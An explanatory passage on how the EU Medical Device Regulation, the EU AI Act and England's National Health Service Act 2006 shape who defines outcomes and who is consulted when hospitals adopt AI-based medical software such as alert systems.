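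The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines a clinical benefit in terms of "patient-relevant" outcomes, but the manufacturer specifies those outcomes in its evaluation plan. The reviews of "patient-relevant" research found that experts often choose such outcomes without asking patients. Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to disregard or override its output. Much medical software counts as high-risk. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. But developers test the system against metrics and thresholds that they define beforehand, and the Act leaves stakeholders' participation in design to voluntary codes of conduct. The Act's original text set August 2027 as the start date for these duties where the AI is part of a medical device.

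In England, the National Health Service Act 2006 gives patients a broader right. NHS trusts must involve the people who use their services in planning those services, and in proposals that would change how patients receive care. Whether a new alert system counts as such a change is open to argument. If it does, patients could ask to discuss how the trust will judge the system as well as whether to buy it. But the Act allows a trust to involve people by consulting them or by giving them information, so a leaflet might be enough.
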